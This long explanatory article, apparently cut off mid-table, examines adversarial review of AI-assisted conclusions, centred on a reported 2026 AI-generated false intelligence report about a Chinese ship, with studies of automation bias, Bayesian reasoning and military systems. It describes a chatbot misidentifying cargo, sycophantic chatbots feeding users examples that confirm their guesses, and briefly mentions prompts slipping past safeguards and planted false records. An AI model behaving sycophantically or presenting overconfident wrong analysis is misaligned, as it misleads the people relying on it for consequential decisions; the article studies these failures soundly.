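# Adversarial review of AI outputs: testing for overconfidence and automation bias

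## What adversarial review is and what it tests

Adversarial review is a deliberate attempt to show that a conclusion is wrong or overconfident before anyone acts on it. A reviewer supposes that the conclusion is false, works out what the evidence would then look like, and checks whether it does look like that. Armies and intelligence services reviewed their own staff's judgements this way long before chatbots, often through units called red teams. Much of the practice also applies to conclusions that people reach with the help of AI systems. These systems add a new difficulty because they produce fluent, orderly text whether or not the facts are right, so a well-organized answer is a poor sign of careful work.

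### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated within the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. On 18 September 2026, CNN disclosed that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

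The chain began with intelligence about the ship's manifest, which lists its cargo, from US Special Operations Command Pacific, headquartered in Hawaii. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about this material. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

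Four people told CNN that the military then made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another person said military planes were already in the air. Officials did not examine the report closely until just before the operation, when they learned that AI had helped write it and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN's text, reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), attributes the claims that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war" to a single source.

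CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The second question may matter less than it seems, because a former senior official told the network that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that nobody has made the ship's name or the exact date public. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that it is also unknown which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding, and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had made a mistake.

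How the officials found the error is also unclear. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, reads CNN's story as leaving open both this and exactly how the analyst used the tool. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts who checked the underlying information, and Perfil says officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies. Both retell CNN's investigation and name no other source for these details, so it is safer to treat them as unconfirmed.

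The retellings also disagree about how the material reached the AI. In The Indian Express, the analyst feeds the chatbot both the secret and the open material. In Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the system itself combines open sources with signals intelligence from government databases. The difference matters for review because the analyst at least had the records to hand in the first account, but in the second may never have seen the evidence behind the conclusion.

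This account relies on one CNN investigation and a handful of unnamed people. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's questions. Two Democratic members of the House, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, later cited the near miss in a letter to President Trump, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, but they were asking for a briefing and had no independent confirmation. The incident became news because somebody caught it, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. One source told CNN that it was not an isolated case but gave no number.

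### Four faults that one incident can hide

An error by the AI is only one of four faults that can occur in such a chain, and the four need different tests.

The chatbot's output was wrong, which is the only one of the four that the sources report outright. People usually call such an output a hallucination, meaning credible but false information produced by a model. But a system can also be wrong without inventing anything. Keating describes a US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people and was probably due to outdated data in a targeting system. To test for a wrong output, a reviewer has to check the summary against the manifest itself, then check whether the manifest is current and genuine.

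One wrong answer cannot establish overconfidence, which is stated confidence that exceeds the share of answers that prove correct. A tool is well calibrated when the two match. If it attaches "90% sure" to a hundred cargo identifications and ninety turn out right, it is well calibrated despite the ten errors. If only sixty turn out right, it is overconfident. A chatbot that called the cargo "possibly" nuclear would have been wrong about the ship but perhaps reasonable about its own uncertainty.

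It is unclear from the press accounts what confidence the chatbot expressed, or whether any caveat survived into the finished report. If caveats were lost, they may have been removed during formatting, or the analyst may have left them out, as people also do without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to brief colleagues on the uncertainty behind their data. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

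Automation bias is a person's tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary information or their own checking. It can lead to commission errors, in which the person follows the system's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Passing on the false cargo identification was a commission error. It would have been an omission error if the chatbot had cleared a ship that was carrying weapons parts and the analyst had therefore skipped over a strange entry in the manifest.

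Keating writes that the incident would appear to be a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible for the analyst, but it goes slightly beyond the evidence, because an analyst who read the manifest carefully and independently made the same mistake would not fit the definition. The description fits the officers who planned the boarding less well. According to CNN, officials learned that AI had helped produce the report only when they examined it more closely. Until then, the planners were trusting what looked like an ordinary intelligence report, and training in scepticism about chatbots would not have helped them unless somebody had told them that a chatbot was involved.

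The last fault is confirmation bias in the question, where confirmation bias means seeking, noticing or weighting evidence in favour of what one already believes. A user can build it into a prompt without realising. Suppose a user asks an AI system "Which items on this manifest could belong to a nuclear weapons program?" instead of "What is this ship carrying?" If it is a general cargo ship full of pumps, valves and machine parts, the system will nearly always find items to list. A related problem is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with the user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo worries that AI may amplify the biases of heads of government, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis" (Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*).

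It is unclear whether anything like this happened with the Chinese ship, because the press accounts do not give the wording of the analyst's query. The United States was fighting a war over Iran's nuclear ambitions, so an analyst had good reason to have nuclear components in mind, but that does not show that the question was loaded. A reviewer with access to the prompt could easily test this by asking the question again in neutral words, then with the opposite slant, and checking whether the AI's answer about the cargo changes.

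### Proofreading and security testing

Adversarial review overlaps with two more familiar activities. One is proofreading, which checks that a document is consistent and follows the rules for its kind. A proofreader checks that names are spelled correctly, figures match from page to page, and required headings are present. The ship report would probably have done well, since the analyst had used AI to put it into the standard form. Careful proofreading would have made it even more persuasive without requiring anyone to consider what else the cargo might be.

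Security testers attack a model to learn whether they can make it do something its developers meant to prevent, for instance by wording a request so that it slips past the model's safeguards. AI companies often call this red teaming too, which causes some confusion. Security testing produces a finding about the model that holds, more or less, for every later use of it. Adversarial review produces a finding about a single conclusion, such as whether the evidence supports a claim about a particular ship's cargo. How well a model resists attack doesn't determine whether it has read a particular manifest correctly.

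They do meet in one place. If an opponent had planted false shipping records on the open web in the hope that American tools would pick them up, a reviewer of the conclusion would have to think like a security tester for a while. (None of the accounts suggests that this happened.)

Timing is also part of the definition. The officials stopped the boarding before anyone had fully acted on the report, but planes were already in the air and people had been moved because of it. It is also unclear whether the officials set out to refute anything, since they may have been doing a routine last check. The episode therefore shows that checking the evidence late can work, but it is weak evidence for any particular method of checking. Officials told Ynet that no single set of rules governs how the military must verify AI-generated information before using it in operational decisions, so it is hard to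 say what an earlier check would have involved.

### How far a machine's finding should move a belief

Suppose that none of the four faults is present. The tool performs as described, it makes no inflated claims, and the analyst asks a neutral question and thinks about the answer. Its findings can still be mostly false, if the thing it looks for is rare. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect, and its simplest form uses odds:

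posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

In an example with invented figures, one ship in 1,000 carries forbidden cargo, and a screening tool flags 90% of those ships and 5% of the others. The prior odds that a ship carries forbidden cargo are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.90 divided by 0.05, or 18, so the posterior odds for a flagged ship are 18 to 999. That is a probability of 18/1,017, or about 1.8%.

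Counting ships makes this result easier to believe. Among 100,000 ships, 100 are guilty, and the tool flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 innocent ships. Of the 5,085 flagged ships, 90 are guilty, which is again 1.8%. The tool passes the other ten guilty ships, and a reviewer who relies on it could miss them too, which would be an omission error.

People commonly misread the 90% as the chance that a flagged ship is guilty. An analyst who therefore wrote "90% confidence" would overstate the probability by a factor of about fifty, even though the tool had worked as intended. Published error rates can be misread in the same way. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify Hamas targets, made errors as much as 10% of the time. That could mean that one in ten of the people it marked was not a target,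 or that it marked one in ten of the people who were not targets. In a large population, the second would be far worse.

The analyst was looking at existing intelligence about the real Chinese ship's manifest, so the prior may have been well above the one in a thousand for a blind sweep, though nobody has said how far above. With a likelihood ratio of 18, the prior would need to be about one in 19 for a flag to raise the probability to 50%, and a 50% chance is a weak basis for boarding a Chinese vessel.

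The rule also shows which steps in the chain added evidence. An AI system is as likely to produce a well-made report for a wrong finding as for a right one, so a well-made report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. A leading question makes a flag weaker evidence. Suppose a leading prompt raises the share of guilty ships flagged from 90% to 99%, and the share of innocent ships flagged from 5% to 45%. The tool now catches more guilty ships, but the likelihood ratio has dropped from 18 to 2.2, and the probability that a flagged ship is guilty is about 0.2%.

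A review is also evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose the invented reviewer rejects 80% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones. A guilty ship's flag then survives with a probability of 0.9 and an innocent ship's with a probability of 0.2, a ratio of 4.5. Multiplying the odds after the flag by 4.5 gives 81 to 999, or a probability of 7.5%. That is about four times the probability from the flag alone, but still far from certain. A reviewer who approves everything has a ratio of 1, however long the review takes. The multiplication also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the tool's, given what the ship is really carrying. A reviewer who opens the manifest may come close to this independence, but one who reads only the tool's summary of it will tend to make mistakes on the same ships as the tool, and 4.5 will then be too high.

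## Why people accept wrong machine outputs

People often come close to approving whatever a machine produces, and a reviewer who approves everything adds nothing to the machine's finding. Psychologists were studying this habit by the 1990s, mainly in cockpits. People may accept a wrong output because checking takes effort, the machine seems better at the task, their attention is elsewhere, time is short, or someone else seems responsible. These causes overlap, and few experiments isolate any one of them.

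An early experiment showed that a very reliable but imperfect computer aid can make people perform worse. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave volunteers a simulated flight task. One group had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The other group had only the instruments and performed better than the group with the computer. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

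A related report, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, compares how people handled the same events with and without an aid. People with the aid did modestly better when it worked properly. The omission errors appeared when the aid failed to flag a problem, and they came from having the aid, not from a general tendency towards complacency. But students in a simulator have little at stake, and later studies suggest that the stakes matter.

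### Saved effort

Accepting a suggestion is usually less work than checking it, and much less work than replacing it. In an experiment cited by the International AI Safety Report 2026, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) tested how this extra work affected the judgments of 2,784 people. Participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether a greenhouse gas emissions figure, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures by hand so that they could control the errors. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

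People who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through, as one would expect if they were saving effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their raw accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work made people more likely to accept figures, whether right or wrong, but did not make them less accurate overall.

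The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, such as one for the wrong year. They caught only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the emissions-counting rules to spot. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because people were already trying. Effort is therefore only part of the explanation, since someone who doesn't know the accounting rules may study the table for a long time and still approve the wrong figure.

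### Belief that the machine is better

Some people accept an output because they think the machine is more likely to be right than they or anyone else. A faulty accounting system at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution for embezzlement of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. The system did not involve AI, but *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the scandal as a notable case of automation bias. Despite substantial evidence that the system's figures were wrong, people accepted them, along with the unlikely explanation that hundreds of sub-postmasters had stolen money.

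Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested reliance on a chatbot at the Wharton School, using seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal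 scrutiny.

Participants consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. This percentage probably overstates how often the chatbot changed people's answers. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. People also chose when to consult it, presumably often when they were stuck. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, because the researchers assigned access and wrong answers at random.

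Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. Accuracy rose by less, to about 51% if the chatbot was right on half of the puzzles. If the confidence ratings are read as percentages, overconfidence grew from about 20 points to about 26. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot, so they don't seem to have noticed that it was wrong more often.

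A third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether they would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group.

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | First experiment | Third experiment, control | Third experiment, reward and feedback |
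|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The reward and feedback helped everyone, but wrong chatbot answers still lowered the motivated group's scores by almost 19 points. Shaw and Nave introduced the reward and feedback together, so it is unclear which one helped. It may have been the feedback, since the bonus failed in the emissions experiment, though the tasks and payments were different.

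In both studies, people who had a more favourable view of AI were more likely to accept its errors. These designs favoured sceptics, because about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, as were four of the seven emissions figures that counted towards participants' scores. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, a sceptic would have few errors to catch and many chances to reject a correct answer.

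### Divided attention and time pressure

People often want an automated aid because it lets them do something else. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried the company's Autopilot system shortly before the first fatal US crash involving it, in 2016. He wrote that he had driven past exits because he was immersed in emails and calls. The driver in the fatal crash had been watching a film and ignored several alerts, as Kahn and colleagues recount.

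People can also fail to take in what is in front of them. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots in "glass cockpits", where screens replace most of the dials. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to remember expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer who sincerely reports having seen the supporting evidence may be making the same mistake, so it helps to ask exactly where the evidence is.

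In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, time pressure made participants worse at solving puzzles but not noticeably more deferential to the chatbot. Some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had unlimited time. On a puzzle without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% under time pressure and 46.9% without it, with running out of time counted as a wrong answer. Hurried participants did not consult the chatbot more often, and they followed its wrong answers at about the same rate as the others (72.3% compared with 74.6%).

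Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Each person did five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. After most answers, the person received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could switch. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Some advisers were described as having undergone extensive testing and training, and others as still going through it.

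People switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so we can't easily tell how much of the increase came from haste. Time pressure may be harmful mostly because nobody can open and read the original records in seven seconds.

### Diffused responsibility

When several people handle an output, each can assume that someone else has checked it. The officers who planned to board the Chinese ship, for example, were working from a report an analyst had already issued.

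In a separate flight study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation failed to flag and to follow its wrong directives. The second person seems to have added little. If each person missed 40% of problems (an invented figure) and the two checked independently, both would miss only 16%. Each may have counted on the other, or both may have been watching the same aid. The equal error rates fit either explanation.

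Training about automation bias reduced commission errors in this study but not omission errors, perhaps because people learn to doubt a message more easily than they learn to notice a missing one.

Mosier and colleagues found that making their pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, requiring a reviewer's signature does not guarantee that the reviewer will check more carefully.

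### Why a more reliable system can make errors harder to catch

Suppose that a fraction e of a machine's outputs are wrong, that a check catches an error with probability d, that an uncaught error costs L, and that a check costs k. Checking is worthwhile if

e × d × L > k

When errors are rare, checking every output can take more time than it saves. In an invented example, a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error takes 100 minutes to repair. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a 5-minute check saves an average of 8 minutes of repair. If only 1% are wrong, it saves 0.8 minutes, so a sensible person stops checking every output. Checking would still be worthwhile if an error could kill someone, but the reviewer spends the 5 minutes while other people bear the harm, so the reviewer may consider only the time the check takes.

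Experience also makes reviewers more likely to accept wrong outputs. At an error rate of 1%, there is about a 60% chance that a reviewer's first 50 outputs will contain no errors, and a reviewer who has seen none is naturally likely to check a little less carefully.

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the first machine's errors but only 30% of the second's. In 1,000 outputs, the first machine makes 100 errors, of which 20 get through, and the second makes 10, of which 7 get through. The more reliable machine is still better overall, but each of its errors is much more likely to survive review. People who use its output later should therefore take less reassurance from the human check than they would with the first machine.

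There is some evidence that catch rates fall like this. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The variation itself may have kept people alert, so this isn't quite a comparison of good aids with bad ones. Beck and colleagues looked for a similar effect by making the first three emissions figures either all correct or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how people treated the next seven, but three examples may be too few to build much trust.

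Reliable automation also gives people less practice handling its failures. In 2009, ice on parts of Air France Flight 447 led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Stalls were uncommon because onboard systems normally prevented them, and the crash raised concerns that such protection was eroding pilots' skills. A flurry of alerts also made it very hard for this crew to understand what was happening, so lost skill is at most part of the explanation.

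### When people reject good advice

People also reject machine advice that they should have taken, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Studies that Beck and colleagues review found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans overall.

Kahn and colleagues measured both tendencies by giving the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The researchers also count 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's as rejections of correct advice. On the face of it, aversion is a much bigger problem than following wrong advice.

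The 45% is somewhat doubtful. It is a share of 1,592 trials, about the number expected if the analysis included every easier round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45% is about 1,580). In many of those rounds, the advice must have agreed with the person's first answer. If the analysis did include them, it counted people as rejecting good advice when they identified the aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues themselves caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

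The figures for wrong advice have a related problem, because their denominator seems to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model estimates that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and the public 18.2%. The cadets look harder to mislead, but they were also better at the task. They got 77% correct in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public and 50% expected from guessing. A difference remains after the model adjusts for practice scores. Military training may explain it, but the cadets were also volunteers from a single institution and took the survey three years later.

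A person's own ability seems to affect how much they defer. In Horowitz and Kahn's full survey, people who got every practice round wrong switched after more than 25% of AI recommendations, while people with perfect practice scores switched after 18%. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to defer to a well-tested aid, so switching is not necessarily a sign of bias.

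The predicted chance of switching rose from 20% for people with the least AI background to 25% for those with a moderate amount, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the middle group as people who know enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits. The pattern fits that reading, though the differences are modest. People switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, and preferred the AI to the human only when the adviser was still in testing.

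Expertise and a stake in the result may matter more. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four of the latter tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the studies that did find the bias also matched experts to realistic tasks, and they found much weaker evidence for it. Five used online workers on subjects in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. (These groups and two further studies add up to ten, not nine, so the counts are approximate.)

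Whether people accept a wrong output seems to depend a lot on whether they have their own answer and a practical way to test it against the machine's, though a single cause would be too simple an explanation for these results.

People who know the subject have both, and so, to some extent, do people who get immediate feedback. It may also matter whether people answer before seeing advice. Everyone in the aircraft task had to do so, while the puzzle-solvers could go straight to the chatbot. A later section covers experiments on having people decide first.

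### Patriot and Aegis

An organization can push its members towards one error or the other. Kahn and colleagues compared two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, in a paper published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Both systems track incoming aircraft and missiles, guide missiles to intercept them, and can fire without human input while a person supervises.

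During the 2003 Iraq war, the Patriot missile defence system was involved in three friendly fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, partly because operators have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics said that crews were trained with rote drills rather than taught to exercise judgement. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews a reason to trust it.

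In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the attack on a misidentified target, so requiring human approval did not prevent the attack. Automation bias was one of several failures. A 2005 Defense Science Board review also found fault with Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures.

The Navy gives people a larger role. Several sailors take part in identifying a target, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and had warnings of an attack, reported it as military and descending.

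These few incidents do not show that either service's approach is safer. The Navy's single error killed far more people than the Army's three, and the circumstances were very different. Distrust of the equipment does not always make people cautious about firing, either. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction, but told crews who were short of time and had received no correct response to assume that the aircraft was an enemy.

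### Lavender, Maven and the Minab strike

People disagree about whether operators of Israel's Lavender system were deferring to a machine at all. Early reporting described operators with only seconds to decide on targets Lavender had generated. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In their cadet study, Kahn and colleagues cite later reporting by *The Washington Post* and judge that the account of decisions in seconds was probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

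The remedy depends on which account is right. If operators approved targets in seconds because they trusted the system, they needed more time and better training. If commanders had knowingly accepted an error rate of, say, 10%, an operator who approved a wrong target was following policy, and a reviewer would have to challenge the policy.

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System uses computer vision and combines data from many sources to help identify targets. Before 2026, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand. Its use has since expanded, and in the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly relied on it extensively to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Fewer people with less time have fewer chances to notice that a record is wrong, though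 these figures don't show how often the targets were wrong.

The Minab school strike happened during the same war, and preliminary findings indicate that the target data was outdated. These findings do not establish that Maven or another AI system selected the school, or that anyone approved the strike because an AI system recommended it. Outdated data can mislead a person working from a paper list just as easily. To show that automation bias contributed, an investigator would need to know what the targeting system displayed, whether newer information about the building was available, and whether the people who approved the strike had seen it.

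## How AI tools strengthen what the user already believes

An AI tool can make a user overconfident even when everything it returns is true. Many tools look for whatever the user asks them to find, so their results favour what the user already suspects. The user can easily mistake those results for independent support.

### The confirmation loop

In a hypothetical example, an analyst suspects that a foreign fishing fleet is spying on naval bases. The analyst has an AI tool that can search and summarize an archive of reports about the fleet.

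The suspicion shapes the analyst's first query, which is "Find reports that suggest the fleet is watching naval bases" instead of "What does this fleet do?" Psychologists call this a positive test strategy, in which people look for what they would expect to see if their hypothesis were true. The strategy is often sensible, for instance when the thing in question is rare, but people don't seem to notice how much it narrows what they find. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes research by Leung and Urminsky on people who search for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". These people did not recognize or correct for the bias in their queries.

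The tool then retrieves the matching reports, which describe boats that stopped near a base, switched off their tracking transmitters or carried unusual aerials. These reports are all genuine, but the tool leaves out the hundreds of reports about boats that caught fish and went home, because the analyst did not ask for them.

Next, the analyst asks for a one-page summary. A page has little room for exceptions, so the summary omits that one of the boats had engine trouble and two were sheltering from a storm. It keeps the true statement that eleven boats stopped within ten miles of a naval base.

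The analyst, now more confident, asks "Which of these boats work for naval intelligence?" This narrower query assumes that some of them do, so nobody is now asking whether the fleet is spying at all. The tool can respond with the most likely candidates, and the analyst will probably investigate those.

An AI tool's answer can strengthen what the user already believes even if a fact-checker would find no errors in it. Batista and Griffiths distinguish hallucinations, which introduce falsehoods, from sycophancy, which biases the selection of data that people see.

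An ordinary search engine could do most of this too, and the tool in the example is not sycophantic, since it returned the supporting reports the analyst asked for. A language model can make the loop worse by writing as many new supporting arguments as the user asks for. It can also be sycophantic when the user wants a balanced answer.

### What 200 supporting reports are worth

Suppose the invented archive holds 1,000 relevant reports, 200 of them fit the hostile reading, and the tool returns those 200. That looks like a lot of evidence, and reading all the returned reports could take days.

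The value of the 200 supporting reports as evidence depends on what the tool would have returned if the fleet were innocent. A large archive about any fleet will include some boats that stopped in odd places. If the tool would have found 200 either way, their number has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence for either hypothesis. This happens if the tool always returns the 200 closest matches.

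The analyst can test the suspicion by comparing the share of reports that fit it, 20%, with the share that each hypothesis predicts. If data from other fleets show that about 20% of reports look suspicious when a fleet only fishes, and about 30% when it spies, then this archive looks like that of an ordinary fishing fleet, which counts against the suspicion. If the figure for ordinary fleets were 5%, the same 20% would support it. The analyst cannot settle this from the 200 reports alone, without knowing about the other 800 and about other fleets.

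A smaller sample shows how large the mistake can be. The analyst draws 50 reports at random, and 10 of them fit the hostile reading. With the 30% and 20% figures, a report that fits is 1.5 times as probable if the fleet is spying (0.30 / 0.20). A report that does not fit is 0.875 times as probable (0.70 / 0.80). The likelihood ratios are:

the 10 fitting reports alone: 1.5^10 ≈ 58

all 50 reports: 1.5^10 × 0.875^40 ≈ 0.28

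An analyst who sees only the ten reports that fit spying would multiply the odds of spying by 58, while one who sees all fifty would divide them by about 3.6. The calculation treats the reports as independent, but some copy others, so the real ratios would probably be closer to 1. Even so, leaving out the other forty reports would make the analyst think spying more likely instead of less.

Getting the percentages is the hard part, because somebody has to go through the records of fleets known to be harmless. An analyst without time for that can at least find out how many relevant reports the archive holds, then ask the tool for reports suggesting that the fleet only fishes.

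### Why a rational person can be misled

Batista and Griffiths argue that even a perfectly rational user, not prone to wishful thinking, would fall into the loop if they did not know how the tool chose its examples.

In their model, the user starts with some data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀). The user picks one hypothesis, h*, with a probability equal to their belief in it, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot responds with a new example, d₁, and the user updates by Bayes' rule:

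p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If the chatbot ignores h* and draws its examples from the process the user is trying to understand, repeated updating leads to the true hypothesis, or to the closest one the user has considered. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws from p(d | h*), giving examples one would expect if the user's hypothesis were true. The user takes them for a fair sample and updates in the same way.

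Each user becomes more and more certain of h*, because every new example is typical of it. But across many such users, the average belief in each hypothesis stays where it was. To see why, let p(d₁) be the overall probability that users give to an example before they see it. Users pick hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, and the chatbot draws examples from the hypothesis it hears, so p(d₁) is also how often the chatbot produces that example. The average updated belief, summed over all possible examples, is therefore

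Σ p(d₁) × [p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / p(d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The two p(d₁) terms cancel, and the probabilities p(d₁ | h) add up to 1, which leaves the belief that users started with.

In a hypothetical example, a hundred people see the sequence 2-4-6 and have to guess its rule. Each is 70% sure that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and 30% sure that it is "any three even numbers". If the numbers run from 2 to 20 and can repeat, 8 sequences fit the narrow rule and 1,000 fit the wide one.

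Seventy people tell the chatbot their guess, the narrow rule, and it shows them a sequence such as 8-10-12. They assume the sequence is a random example, which would have a probability of 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the wide one. The apparent likelihood ratio is 125, so their confidence rises from 70% to 99.7%. But the chatbot chose the sequence to match their guess and would have done so whichever rule was true, so the real likelihood ratio is 1 and their confidence should have stayed at 70%.

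The other thirty people name the wide rule. Nearly all of them see an example like 14-2-8, which rules out the narrow rule, and become certain of the wide one. The average belief in the narrow rule across the whole group is still 70%, and the group is no better informed than before, even though almost everyone in it is now sure.

This result is fairly mild because it assumes that people name hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If all one hundred people instead named their favourite hypothesis, average belief in the narrow rule would jump to 99.7%, even if the wide rule were true.

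### An experiment with 557 people

Batista and Griffiths tested the model with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason's participants had to discover a hidden rule for sequences such as 2-4-6 by proposing sequences of their own. The rule was "increasing numbers", but someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would typically try 8-10-12 and seldom try a sequence that didn't fit their hypothesis. Their tests therefore seemed to confirm a rule that was too narrow.

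In the modified version, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. The researchers recruited 557 people online and gave different participants different versions of the chatbot. Everyone started with 2-4-6 and went through three rounds. In each round, they saw a sequence, stated what they thought the rule was, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right.

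| Version of the chatbot | How it chose sequences | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
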